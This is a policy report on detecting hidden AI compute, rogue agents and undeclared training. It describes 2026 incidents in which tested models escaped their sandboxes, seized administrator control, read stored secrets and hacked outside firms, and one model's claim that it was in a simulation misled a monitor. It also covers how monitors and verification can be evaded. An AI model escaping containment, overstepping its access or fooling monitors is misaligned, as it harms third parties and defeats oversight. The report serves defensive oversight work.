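In ordinary use, that many chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the laws on frontier models do. It is also based on capacity instead of total operations, so a data centre can apply it when the customer places the order.

Several provisions address arrangements that can obscure who is using the compute. The rule covers direct and indirect access, which should include resale, and compute provided "to or for" a company, which should include contract work. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre starts serving a covered company above the threshold after the chips are sold, whoever owns or operates it needs a licence. Centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to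 get one.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

This is the closest the US has come to mandatory customer checks for compute, but it would not give an agency everything it needs. The rule concerns exports and overseas data centres, so the gap that CNAS described in June appears to remain for data centres inside the United States. It counts capacity within one data centre or across linked ones, a definition that would not require anyone to add up what a customer gets from five unconnected providers. It also relies on companies to apply for licences, so a supplier that fails to discover its customer's real owner may never contact the government.

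Some of the rule's details could change, because the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to attract particular attention. The firm also considers the rule's account of whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal open to dispute. That could matter to Megaspeed, since selling remote access may have been lawful at the time.

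### Cost, customers abroad and privacy

Customer checks cost more per sale for a small provider than for Amazon, because much of the expense is fixed. Egan and Heim would limit this burden mainly through the threshold, which should exclude developers who are nowhere near frontier AI. This is convincing for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since a provider with a few hundred accelerators could never have a customer who reached it. It is less convincing for a threshold of 750 H100s. But a cluster that size costs about $40 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of capital costs, so a provider should be able to afford to investigate who owns a customer that rents all of it. An agency could reduce the burden by verifying each company once and letting every provider rely on the result. This would also give each company a single identifier that could be used to add up its workloads across providers.

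Customers might respond by moving to providers in countries without such checks, so Egan and Heim consider common international standards essential to the scheme's long-term success. The November rule avoids part of the problem because it applies to American chips in any country. The department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But the rule does not cover a data centre full of Huawei chips, and making it stricter gives foreign customers more reason to use one.

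Egan and Heim reply to privacy concerns that providers already know how much compute each customer uses, so the scheme needs no new surveillance of code or data. But sending those records to a central body changes who can see them. A list of every large customer's compute use would let a competitor estimate the size of a company's next model. The government's power to collect such a list also has constitutional limits.

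The codes that Seferis and Fist suggest would reduce the exposure. Providers could keep customers' names to themselves and send the agency only a code and the amount of computing power used for each large job. The agency would request a name when the total for one code crossed the threshold. A code reveals little on its own, although anyone who knew that a particular company had rented 50,000 accelerators in March could probably pick out its code.

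## Noticing autonomous AI agents in the infrastructure

Customer checks can establish which company is responsible for a cluster, but an AI agent may misuse the cluster without that company's knowledge. This makes agents the hardest of the agency's three targets to detect. Hidden data centres draw megawatts of power and hidden customers have contracts with somebody, but a misbehaving agent may be running on declared machines for a customer who has passed every check.

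### Why hardware readings reveal so little

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The model runs on accelerators and produces text, including commands. The program carries out the commands, for example by opening a file or contacting a website, and returns the results to the model. The program often runs on a different computer, which may belong to a different company. The accelerators perform the same kind of inference whether the commands repair a database or delete it, so chip readings and power meters can't reliably distinguish the two.

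An agent can also run on a tiny share of a cluster's compute. One eight-accelerator server, which is 0.008% of a cluster with 100,000 accelerators, can be enough to run a capable model.

Even a large group of agents might not stand out. At OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If one server could run 50 agents at once (an illustrative figure), the group would need 24 servers, or about 0.2% of the cluster.

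### Permission and ownership

An agency would need records of what agents do, such as the accounts they use and the computers they contact. Which records are useful depends on whether the agent has permission for its actions and whose machines it is using.

| Case | Signals | Who holds them | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent doing authorised work | New machines requested, activity without a human session | The company using the agent, and its cloud provider | Scheduled jobs, software that adds servers when demand rises |
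| Agent exceeding its authority inside a developer's own systems | Credentials used for an unusual purpose, outbound traffic from a closed environment, new administrator accounts | The developer's security team | An engineer fixing an urgent fault, an approved security test |
| Agent on compute that nobody assigned to it | Payments, new accounts, large file transfers, machines with no known owner | Cloud providers, payment companies, the owners of the machines | A new customer, a nightly backup, a forgotten server |

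Most agent activity is authorised work, and the amount is growing. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026), Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Activity with no human present is now too common to be suspicious in itself. An agent starting other agents is not necessarily a bad sign either, because developers train some models to delegate work. The agency's main task here is to recognise authorised work quickly and ignore it.

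When an agent exceeds its authority inside a developer's systems, the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A cloud provider sees only valid requests from a paying customer's account. To know that a request was improper, someone has to compare it with what the agent was supposed to be doing, which is usually recorded in the developer's files.

With unassigned compute, the evidence is scattered among companies that may have no dealings with each other. The agent's commands might run on a stranger's computer while its model stays where it was. This happened from 9 July, when OpenAI's agents ran commands on a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. Modal said that nobody had compromised its platform, and the activity could have looked to Modal like the customer's own software.

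More worryingly, an agent could copy its model to other machines. Moving the 800 gigabytes of a 400-billion-parameter model takes nearly two hours over a one-gigabit connection. A developer that blocks most outbound traffic might notice a transfer that large. But an agent built on a freely downloadable model wouldn't need to take anything out of a developer's systems, and its download would look like any other download of that model.

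### Who noticed the OpenAI incident

During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models left their test environments and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI technical report records when people or software noticed warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent leaving messages for others and using the internet without permission | An OpenAI team | The news did not reach the leaders of the July response in a form that made its importance clear |
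| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points | OpenAI's security software | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage in a shared software service | OpenAI's monitoring system | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Related warning signs in security records | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
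| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI's security software | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible |

Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response. The decision on 27 June is easier to understand, because a hacking test is an obvious innocent explanation for a port sweep.

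The response on 19 July also took hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security software itself, and created new workloads on OpenAI's cloud cluster. An agency that depended on that security software would have had reason to doubt the software's readings from then on.

Finding every copy of the model took longer still. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using that family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was handling little traffic. OpenAI had full access to its own machines and a strong reason to look, so an outside agency with less access could hardly expect to do better without an accurate inventory.

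Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted through security readings and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model it used. It later found that the agents had been in its systems for about two and a half days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

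### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Staff began the review on 23 July and found signs of unexpected internet access the same day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents in which a model being tested had broken into an outside organisation's systems.

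The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The only outside defence that worked in time to limit the damage was at PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Its security systems automatically removed a malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had installed it.

The records had therefore been available for about three months, and once somebody searched them, finding the incidents took a day. The office of US Rep. Casar argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

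The first search also missed some transcripts. A later assessment by Anthropic describes a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in those transcripts in August. Anthropic then widened the review to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these (1.9%) for signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

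The four incidents involved only seven runs, or roughly one in 69 million of the transcripts. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 481,000 transcripts along with those seven. Reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged, at one minute each, would have taken one person about 85 years of full-time work. Any agency reviewing transcripts at this scale would have to use AI for most of the reading.

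Before July, Anthropic mainly monitored the agents its employees used for programming. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. For most evaluations, staff reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A commentary on the company's own risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that after-the-fact monitoring also did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

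### Whether an outside agency would have known sooner

The answer depends on what the agency received. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of data, based on the companies' accounts.

| What the agency receives | OpenAI incident | Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip readings and power draw | No warning | No warning |
| The developer's security alerts | A possible warning on 27 June and a stronger one on 5 July | No warning, because the developer had no alert to pass on |
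| Network traffic matched to each declared job | Possibly from 26 May | Possibly during the tests, if the agency covered the outside evaluator |
| Reports from victims | By 16 July, after the attack on Hugging Face | No warning |

Chip and power readings would have been useless because the models ran on machines their developers had assigned to scheduled tests. The agency could have received the 27 June alert, but OpenAI's own staff saw it, accepted an explanation for it, and let the test continue. An outsider with less context would probably have accepted the same explanation.

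The discovery on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service was a better opportunity. It came three days before the agents regained internet access and six days before they got into Hugging Face's systems. An agency could have asked then whether it was safe to resume testing. An outsider is well placed to ask this because the team running a test has a schedule to keep.

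Network records might have given the earliest warning. Developers had intended many of these test environments to have no internet access, so any connection from them to an outside website would have contradicted the declaration. The agency would have needed to trace traffic to individual jobs, because computers in the same buildings make thousands of legitimate software downloads. In Anthropic's case, it would also have needed data from the evaluation partner, a much smaller company that might not be covered by any rule for large data centres.

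Outbound traffic alone doesn't reveal a problem when a test is supposed to have internet access. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately connected the model, so an observer would have needed a list of permitted destinations to spot anything wrong in the traffic records. The episode also suggests that government bodies can have the same problems as companies.

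An agency might have helped most by connecting the two investigations. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. If an agency had received detailed reports from both companies, it might have connected them two or three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have stopped the agents from advancing further into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July.

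A legal duty to report incidents would help only if it applied early enough. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would give developers seven days to report security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the three incidents, and OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of the final alert, so the bill would not have sped up either disclosure. But if the bill had covered the 5 July discovery, a report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face.

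For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days working at OpenAI. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, where earlier accounts had described one or two. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May sighting, the June alert and the outage, the events an agency would most want to examine.

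### What cloud security tools already detect

Cloud companies already sell threat detection that covers some of these signals. Amazon's GuardDuty, for example, analyses records of account activity and network traffic. It can warn a customer when someone uses a server's credentials from outside Amazon's cloud, or when a server contacts an address associated with criminals. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud has similar alerts, as well as some specifically for AI applications, such as alerts for attempts to make a model ignore its instructions.

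The customer has to turn these services on, and then receives the alerts and decides what to do. The services look for signs that an intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, has taken over an account. An agent that uses its own credentials within its normal permissions may not trigger an alert, even if its task is harmful.

Even so, these signals have the best record so far. The 19 July alert at OpenAI concerned unusual use of accounts and permissions, and Hugging Face found its intruder by combining ordinary security data. OpenAI has since begun applying the same minimum monitoring across its research systems, covering accounts, networks and the software that controls its machines. An agency could ask every large developer to meet that minimum. Developers would still do the detection themselves, while the agency could check that the records existed and covered every large group of machines.

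### Agent identifiers

Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack, which is an argument for agent identifiers. A developer or customer would register each agent when starting it and link the identifier to a responsible person or company. The registration could also state which model the agent uses and what it is permitted to do. The agent would attach a signed identifier to its requests, and the computers it contacted would record the identifier.

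*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) includes such identifiers among possible measures for governing agents. They would help most with authorised agents. If a data centre received an unexplained request for 200 servers at three in the morning, its operator could check the identifier and find that the request was part of a registered job. The agency could then spend its time on requests that identifiers didn't explain.

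Identifiers are much less useful when an agent uses someone else's credentials. OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to human users of Hugging Face and other services, so their requests would have appeared to come from those people. A website can't refuse every visitor who lacks an agent identifier, because most human visitors don't have one. A cloud provider has more control over its own systems and could require an identifier before any automated program rents a server or creates an administrator account.

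An identifier also needs to be linked to a log. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents and records of permissions, instructions, tool use and approvals. It distinguishes agents that a user told to break into a system, agents that did so after vague instructions, and agents whose actions nobody could have anticipated. The network traffic might be identical in all three cases, so an investigator would need the instructions and approvals to tell them apart.

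### Monitoring agents as they act

Logs help after an incident, but to stop an agent, a person or an automated monitor has to read them while it is still working. Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure existed for doing this at the scale at which companies were deploying agents. Recording every step is expensive, and the records are spread among companies that don't share them. Automated monitors add to computing costs, and people still have to judge the alerts. They cite a survey in which 71% of staff in security operations centres reported burnout.

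Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring risky agents more closely than harmless ones and agreeing on a common format for records. An agent that summarises meetings would need less attention than one that checks loan applications. Checks that need little computing power can also show where to run more demanding ones. Anthropic used this approach to reduce the extra computing power needed for one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1%.

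The largest developers have made progress since then. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. The monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a concern. In the most severe cases, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, it took five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests.

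OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used the incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would detect something unfamiliar.

Anthropic's tests suggest that monitors should not rely too heavily on a model's reasoning. Its new after-the-fact monitors caught the other incidents it examined but missed the one involving PyPI, where the monitor found no real harm because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. A record of an outbound connection is harder to dismiss, since it shows that the connection was made regardless of the model's reasoning.

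These improvements cover only two companies' own models on systems they control. They do not provide the shared records that Srikumar and Nguyen describe, and most businesses have far smaller security teams than these two. An agency could also have trouble using commercial AI models to investigate an attack. When Hugging Face tried to do so, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable model on its own machines, and an agency would be wise to have one ready.

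### Looking for unusual inference

Watching for sudden increases in inference would take less work than reading logs. Goemans and colleagues consider this as a way for cloud providers to detect people misusing AI. Their paper is about "non-model gains", improvements in what an AI system can do that don't come from a better underlying model. One source of these gains is letting a model work for longer or try many answers. This helps when searching software for security flaws, so a provider might in principle notice the extra computing.

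Goemans and colleagues doubt that the increase would be large enough to stand out. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens. A business customer's use could easily change by that much between a quiet afternoon and a busy one. An agent that has departed from its assigned task may be even harder to spot, because it can use the same amount of inference as before for something else.

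They think the signals would work better together. If a classifier flagged dangerous content just as a customer's inference use jumped, the provider might have grounds to inspect a small part of the logs. It would not need to if the activity fitted a verified customer's known business. They also question whether providers could monitor content on the necessary scale legally and at a reasonable cost, and note that nobody has studied the feasibility in depth.

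The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for monitoring logs and identity. People and systems noticed them through account activity, network behaviour, an outage and saved transcripts, and none did so by measuring inference. This evidence was useful only where somebody had kept the records and looked at them. Such records also reveal far more about a company's business than a count of chip-hours does, so an agency would find it harder to justify routine access to them.

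Inference readings could still be useful on machines that have no reason to run a model. If a hospital rents accelerators for medical imaging and one server suddenly starts running a large language model day and night, the change is noticeable even though the total amount of computing is small. A model starting to run on an account that has been inactive for months would also be noticeable. The provider could phone the customer and ask whether anyone there had started the job, without reading any of its contents.

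## Checking an operator's own account of its computing

An agency that receives logs, readings and customer files still has to check whether they cover everything a cluster did. One way is compute accounting, in which the agency calculates how many accelerator-hours the cluster could have supplied, subtracts the hours its operator has declared, and asks about the rest.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators. In a 30-day month it can supply

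100,000 × 720 hours = 72 million accelerator-hours.

The operator declares 45 million chip-hours of serving customers, 20 million of research, and 5 million when machines were idle or under repair. That leaves 2 million chip-hours unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, those hours could have supplied about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. But four such months would be enough for a run above the threshold, so the agency would have to keep a running total of unexplained hours.

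The agency can check the 72 million against independent estimates of the site's capacity. The declared hours are harder to check, because an operator could shrink the remainder to nothing by describing forbidden training as customer service. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues break the problem into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
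2. Does it comply with the rules?
3. Does it account for all the time on known clusters?
4. Are there clusters that nobody has declared?

A cheating operator would exploit whichever question inspectors check least well. Several small violations could also add up to a large one, so the researchers suggest setting the limit for each question at, say, half the overall limit.

### Shavit's original design

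*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs, and later designs draw heavily on it. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The operator would store the copy, and the chip would either keep a hash of it, which is a short string calculated from the data, or send the hash to the inspectors. Any change to the copy would change the hash, so the operator could not later swap the copy for another.

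The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would test whether training according to the transcript produces the stored copies. They would also examine a random sample of chips to confirm the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of physical tampering.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. The table shows the results for an owner of 100,000 H100s.

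| Training run (FLOP) | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---:|
| 5.8 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 13,300 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 |

With these numbers of inspections, the chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end is 90%, if each chip saves a copy about every ten days. Strictly, the numbers apply to a run that continues to twice the size shown. Large runs take few inspections to catch because they use so many of the owner's chips.

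Shavit acknowledges two gaps in the design. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold in 2023 might lack the necessary security features. The chip's software also could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. The guarantee would then cover only chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored. The training classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 might narrow the second gap.

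### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Shavit compares the system to nuclear inspection. At a nuclear site, inspectors add deliveries to the opening stock of uranium or plutonium, then subtract outgoing shipments and the closing stock. The operator must explain any difference larger than the likely measurement error. Nuclear equipment can also serve more than one purpose, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

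The staff needed also looks manageable. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Their combined capacity is about twice the world's actual AI computing capacity in 2026. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in that world would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

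Accounting for compute is also less intrusive than accounting for electricity would be. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that high-end AI chips have relatively few uses outside AI, while electricity has countless.

Diverted uranium still exists, and an inspector can weigh what is left, but an accelerator-hour is gone when the hour ends, and the chip looks the same whatever it did. Compute accounts therefore depend on evidence recorded at the time.

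Uranium's enrichment level indicates its possible use, because bombs need much more highly enriched material than ordinary power stations do. A harmless AI training run and a dangerous one, however, can use identical hardware and differ only in their code and data. Inspectors may therefore have to check the code and data, which are the operator's most valuable secrets, preferably without seeing them.

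The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb changes little, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't hold back a particular capability forever, but could give governments time to prepare defences.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Shavit's design needs chips with special features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) instead proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, which could work with existing chips. A gateway device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would calculate a hash of the data passing through and send only the hash to the inspectors. The operator would store the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching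 data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them.

Rival governments might not trust processors supplied by each other. The design avoids this problem with passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre to give each side its own copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, who can confirm that the hashes match the traffic. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them.

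Traffic records can't reveal a computation whose results stay inside the building, which is a serious limit if an operator can benefit from a model without moving it. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, and they recommend separate checks on activity inside the cluster. The method also assumes that the cluster has no unrecorded connection to the outside, so someone would have to monitor the site physically to make sure.

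The researchers have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. Other companies' equipment already processes traffic at such speeds, so closing the gap may only require engineering work. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

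### Re-running a sample of the work

A hash proves that the operator has not changed a record since hashing it, but not that the record was true. Inspectors can test whether it was true by repeating some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust and comparing the results.

To check inference, inspectors would run the declared model on a stored request and see whether it produces the recorded answer, which takes little computing. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so to check training they would start from one saved version of the model and repeat a short stretch. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes running such tests in a secure environment that gives inspectors only a result in an agreed format.

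Rerunning an honest operator's work may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A model's answer can also depend on which other requests the server was processing at the same time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition and a fix for each, such as recording the random numbers the model used or rerunning a whole batch of requests together.

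Until operators adopt the fixes, inspectors have to accept small differences in results, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that a cheating operator controls every answer. Exact repetition would close most of this gap. DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that gives identical results each time, reportedly with little loss of speed.

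Operators would also have to store customers' requests, which may include medical records or government secrets. Storage would cost only around 0.01% as much as the inference. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since some customers choose services that promise to keep no data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days, letting large customers store their own, or having inspectors choose a random sample of the hashes so that the operator keeps only the matching records.

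### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the work is misdeclared, the chance that 300 checks find at least one case is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of records makes almost no difference to this chance, so a large cluster needs about as many checks as a small one. If only 0.1% is misdeclared, 300 checks find a case just 26% of the time, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks raise this to 96%.

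One percent is a meaningful amount. On the 100,000-accelerator cluster, it is 720,000 accelerator-hours a month, or about 10^24 FLOP.

The formula is valid only if the operator hands over the hashes before learning which records the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors sample in proportion to compute. A big training job might be one record among a million. If every record is equally likely to be chosen, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of picking that job, even if it used 1% of the cluster's time. Dividing all work into units of one accelerator-hour would solve this.

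The 95% chance of detection assumes that a check identifies every false record it examines. If checks identify only half of them, the chance falls to 78%. Checks can also produce false alarms. If rounding differences make 1% of honest records fail, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, fewer than one honest record in about 6,000 could fail.

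Above all, inspectors can't sample work that the operator left out of the records. Random checks test whether the declared hours are accurate, but the agency still needs the subtraction at the start of this section to find out whether the records are complete. Kimpson's power monitor, which raises an alarm when a GPU does something other than its declared work, might help with both.

### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

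In November 2026, two proposals applied compute accounting to the broader question of how a company divides its compute between research and serving customers. Both come from people who want to slow the development of more capable AI, which they call pacing. Lifland calls the companies' reports of this division "verified compute allocation disclosures". Outside auditors would confirm that the compute they can see is divided as the company reported, and that the company has no other compute.

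Lifland would want such accounts even for rules that don't mention compute, such as one that makes a company wait before using a new model internally. An auditor would have to establish that none of the company's internal workloads was running that model. Delaying only the large training runs would also achieve less than it seems, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime and progress could jump when training resumed. On this view, the accounts need to cover everyday research as well as large runs.

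Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would record the GPU-hours, chip type, time and user for every workload. It would also record the code and datasets for research workloads, and the model and number of tokens for inference. The company would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort them by purpose. The table shows an invented example.

| Use of compute | Share |
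|---|---:|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

In a second example, with pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. Companies might publish these figures every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of about 30 projects from the "other research" category. An auditor would choose the projects at random, weighted by their compute. By the sampling formula, if a tenth of that category's compute were really capabilities research, 30 descriptions would include at least one such project 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from its description.

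Classifying the research may be hard, because Dean and Larsen concede they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Re-running a job can prove which code the company ran, but people could still disagree about which category the research belongs in.

Dean and Larsen say that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is a figure they argue for, and it does not come from a trial audit. If it means 6% of all compute, the error for the 100,000-accelerator cluster in one month is

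0.06 × 72 million ≈ 4.3 million accelerator-hours,

which at 4 × 10^14 operations per second is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Whether that error is acceptable depends on the rule. An auditor could easily confirm that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. Enforcing an exact cap of 20% would be harder, because six extra percentage points would give the company 30% more research compute than the cap allowed. The error is too large for enforcing a compute threshold, because it would add up to 10^25 FLOP in under two months on this cluster and in about five days at a site with a million H100-equivalents. The disclosures would therefore complement the agency's other checks on large training runs but could not replace them.

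### Inference only, or training too

Researchers disagree about what to verify first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes two approaches. In inference-only verification, inspectors confirm that monitored machines only run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. In training verification, they confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Training verification is arguably technically harder, but it would let some training continue.

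The reasons for starting with inference are mainly practical: the model doesn't change, and inspectors can re-run each request separately. AI 2040, a plan for managing the development of advanced AI, recommends verifying inference first and training later. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that certain restrictions, such as erasing the machines' memory every few minutes, would let inference continue but probably make training with current methods infeasible. The article's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around such measures, if they could at all. Governments might need about a year to put the measures in place, so they could have two years in total to develop something better.

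Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. One reason for caution is that AI research increasingly consists of inference. Dean and Larsen count the work of a company's internal coding agents as capabilities research when it is aimed at building better AI. A cluster could pass an inference-only check while its agents spent the whole month designing the next model. Another reason is that a pause on training would be hard to maintain if governments had no way to let safe training resume.

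A domestic agency enforcing European or Californian law would have to verify training, because those laws permit training above the thresholds as long as developers meet certain duties. Inference-only checks would still be useful at sites whose operators say they do no training.

### What exists so far

| Tool | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip software that saves copies of a model | On paper |
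| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Design and a software simulation |
| Re-running samples of inference | Engineers are building a pilot on one rack |
| Cryptographic proof of which model answered | Research system |
| Power monitor for declared work | Tests on a single GPU |
| Verified disclosures of compute use | Detailed proposal |

In the pilot, the hardware engineering firm Amodo is combining network taps with a method for checking re-run inference on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. A rack is a sensible place to start, but it is far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The pilot also covers only inference, so it won't settle whether inspectors can verify training.

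Cryptographic proofs could eventually make re-running unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced each response. Such proofs would make declared inference much harder to fake, and Anthropic thinks they could help verify limits on AI development. But each proof covers only one response, so the agency would still have to account for the rest of the cluster's computing time.

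Few people work on this. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers developing the technology. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* called the first of its kind. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but noted that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. An agency with the right to enter a data centre could count the accelerators and compare the operator's logs with its bills long before it could re-run a training job.

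## Connecting the agency to data centres and handling its alerts

Companies hold the logs, meter readings and customer files that could reveal hidden work. An agency has to decide how much to collect and what to do when something looks wrong. If it collects less, it will have to go back to the companies for information more often.

### Three ways to get the data

In the simplest design, compute providers would report summaries. At the end of each month, software would convert a provider's billing records into counts of operations, replace each customer's name with a code and list every job above a size limit. The provider's staff would check the list and send it to the agency, which would add up the totals for each code and compare them with its register of clusters.

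Monthly summaries cost little, and a thief who stole them would learn how much compute large customers use but little about their models. However, a job that began on the first of the month would not appear in a report for about 30 days, and a 100-megawatt site with recent chips can reach the Californian threshold in 25 days. The agency would also have only the provider's word, which is weak evidence if the provider is the developer.

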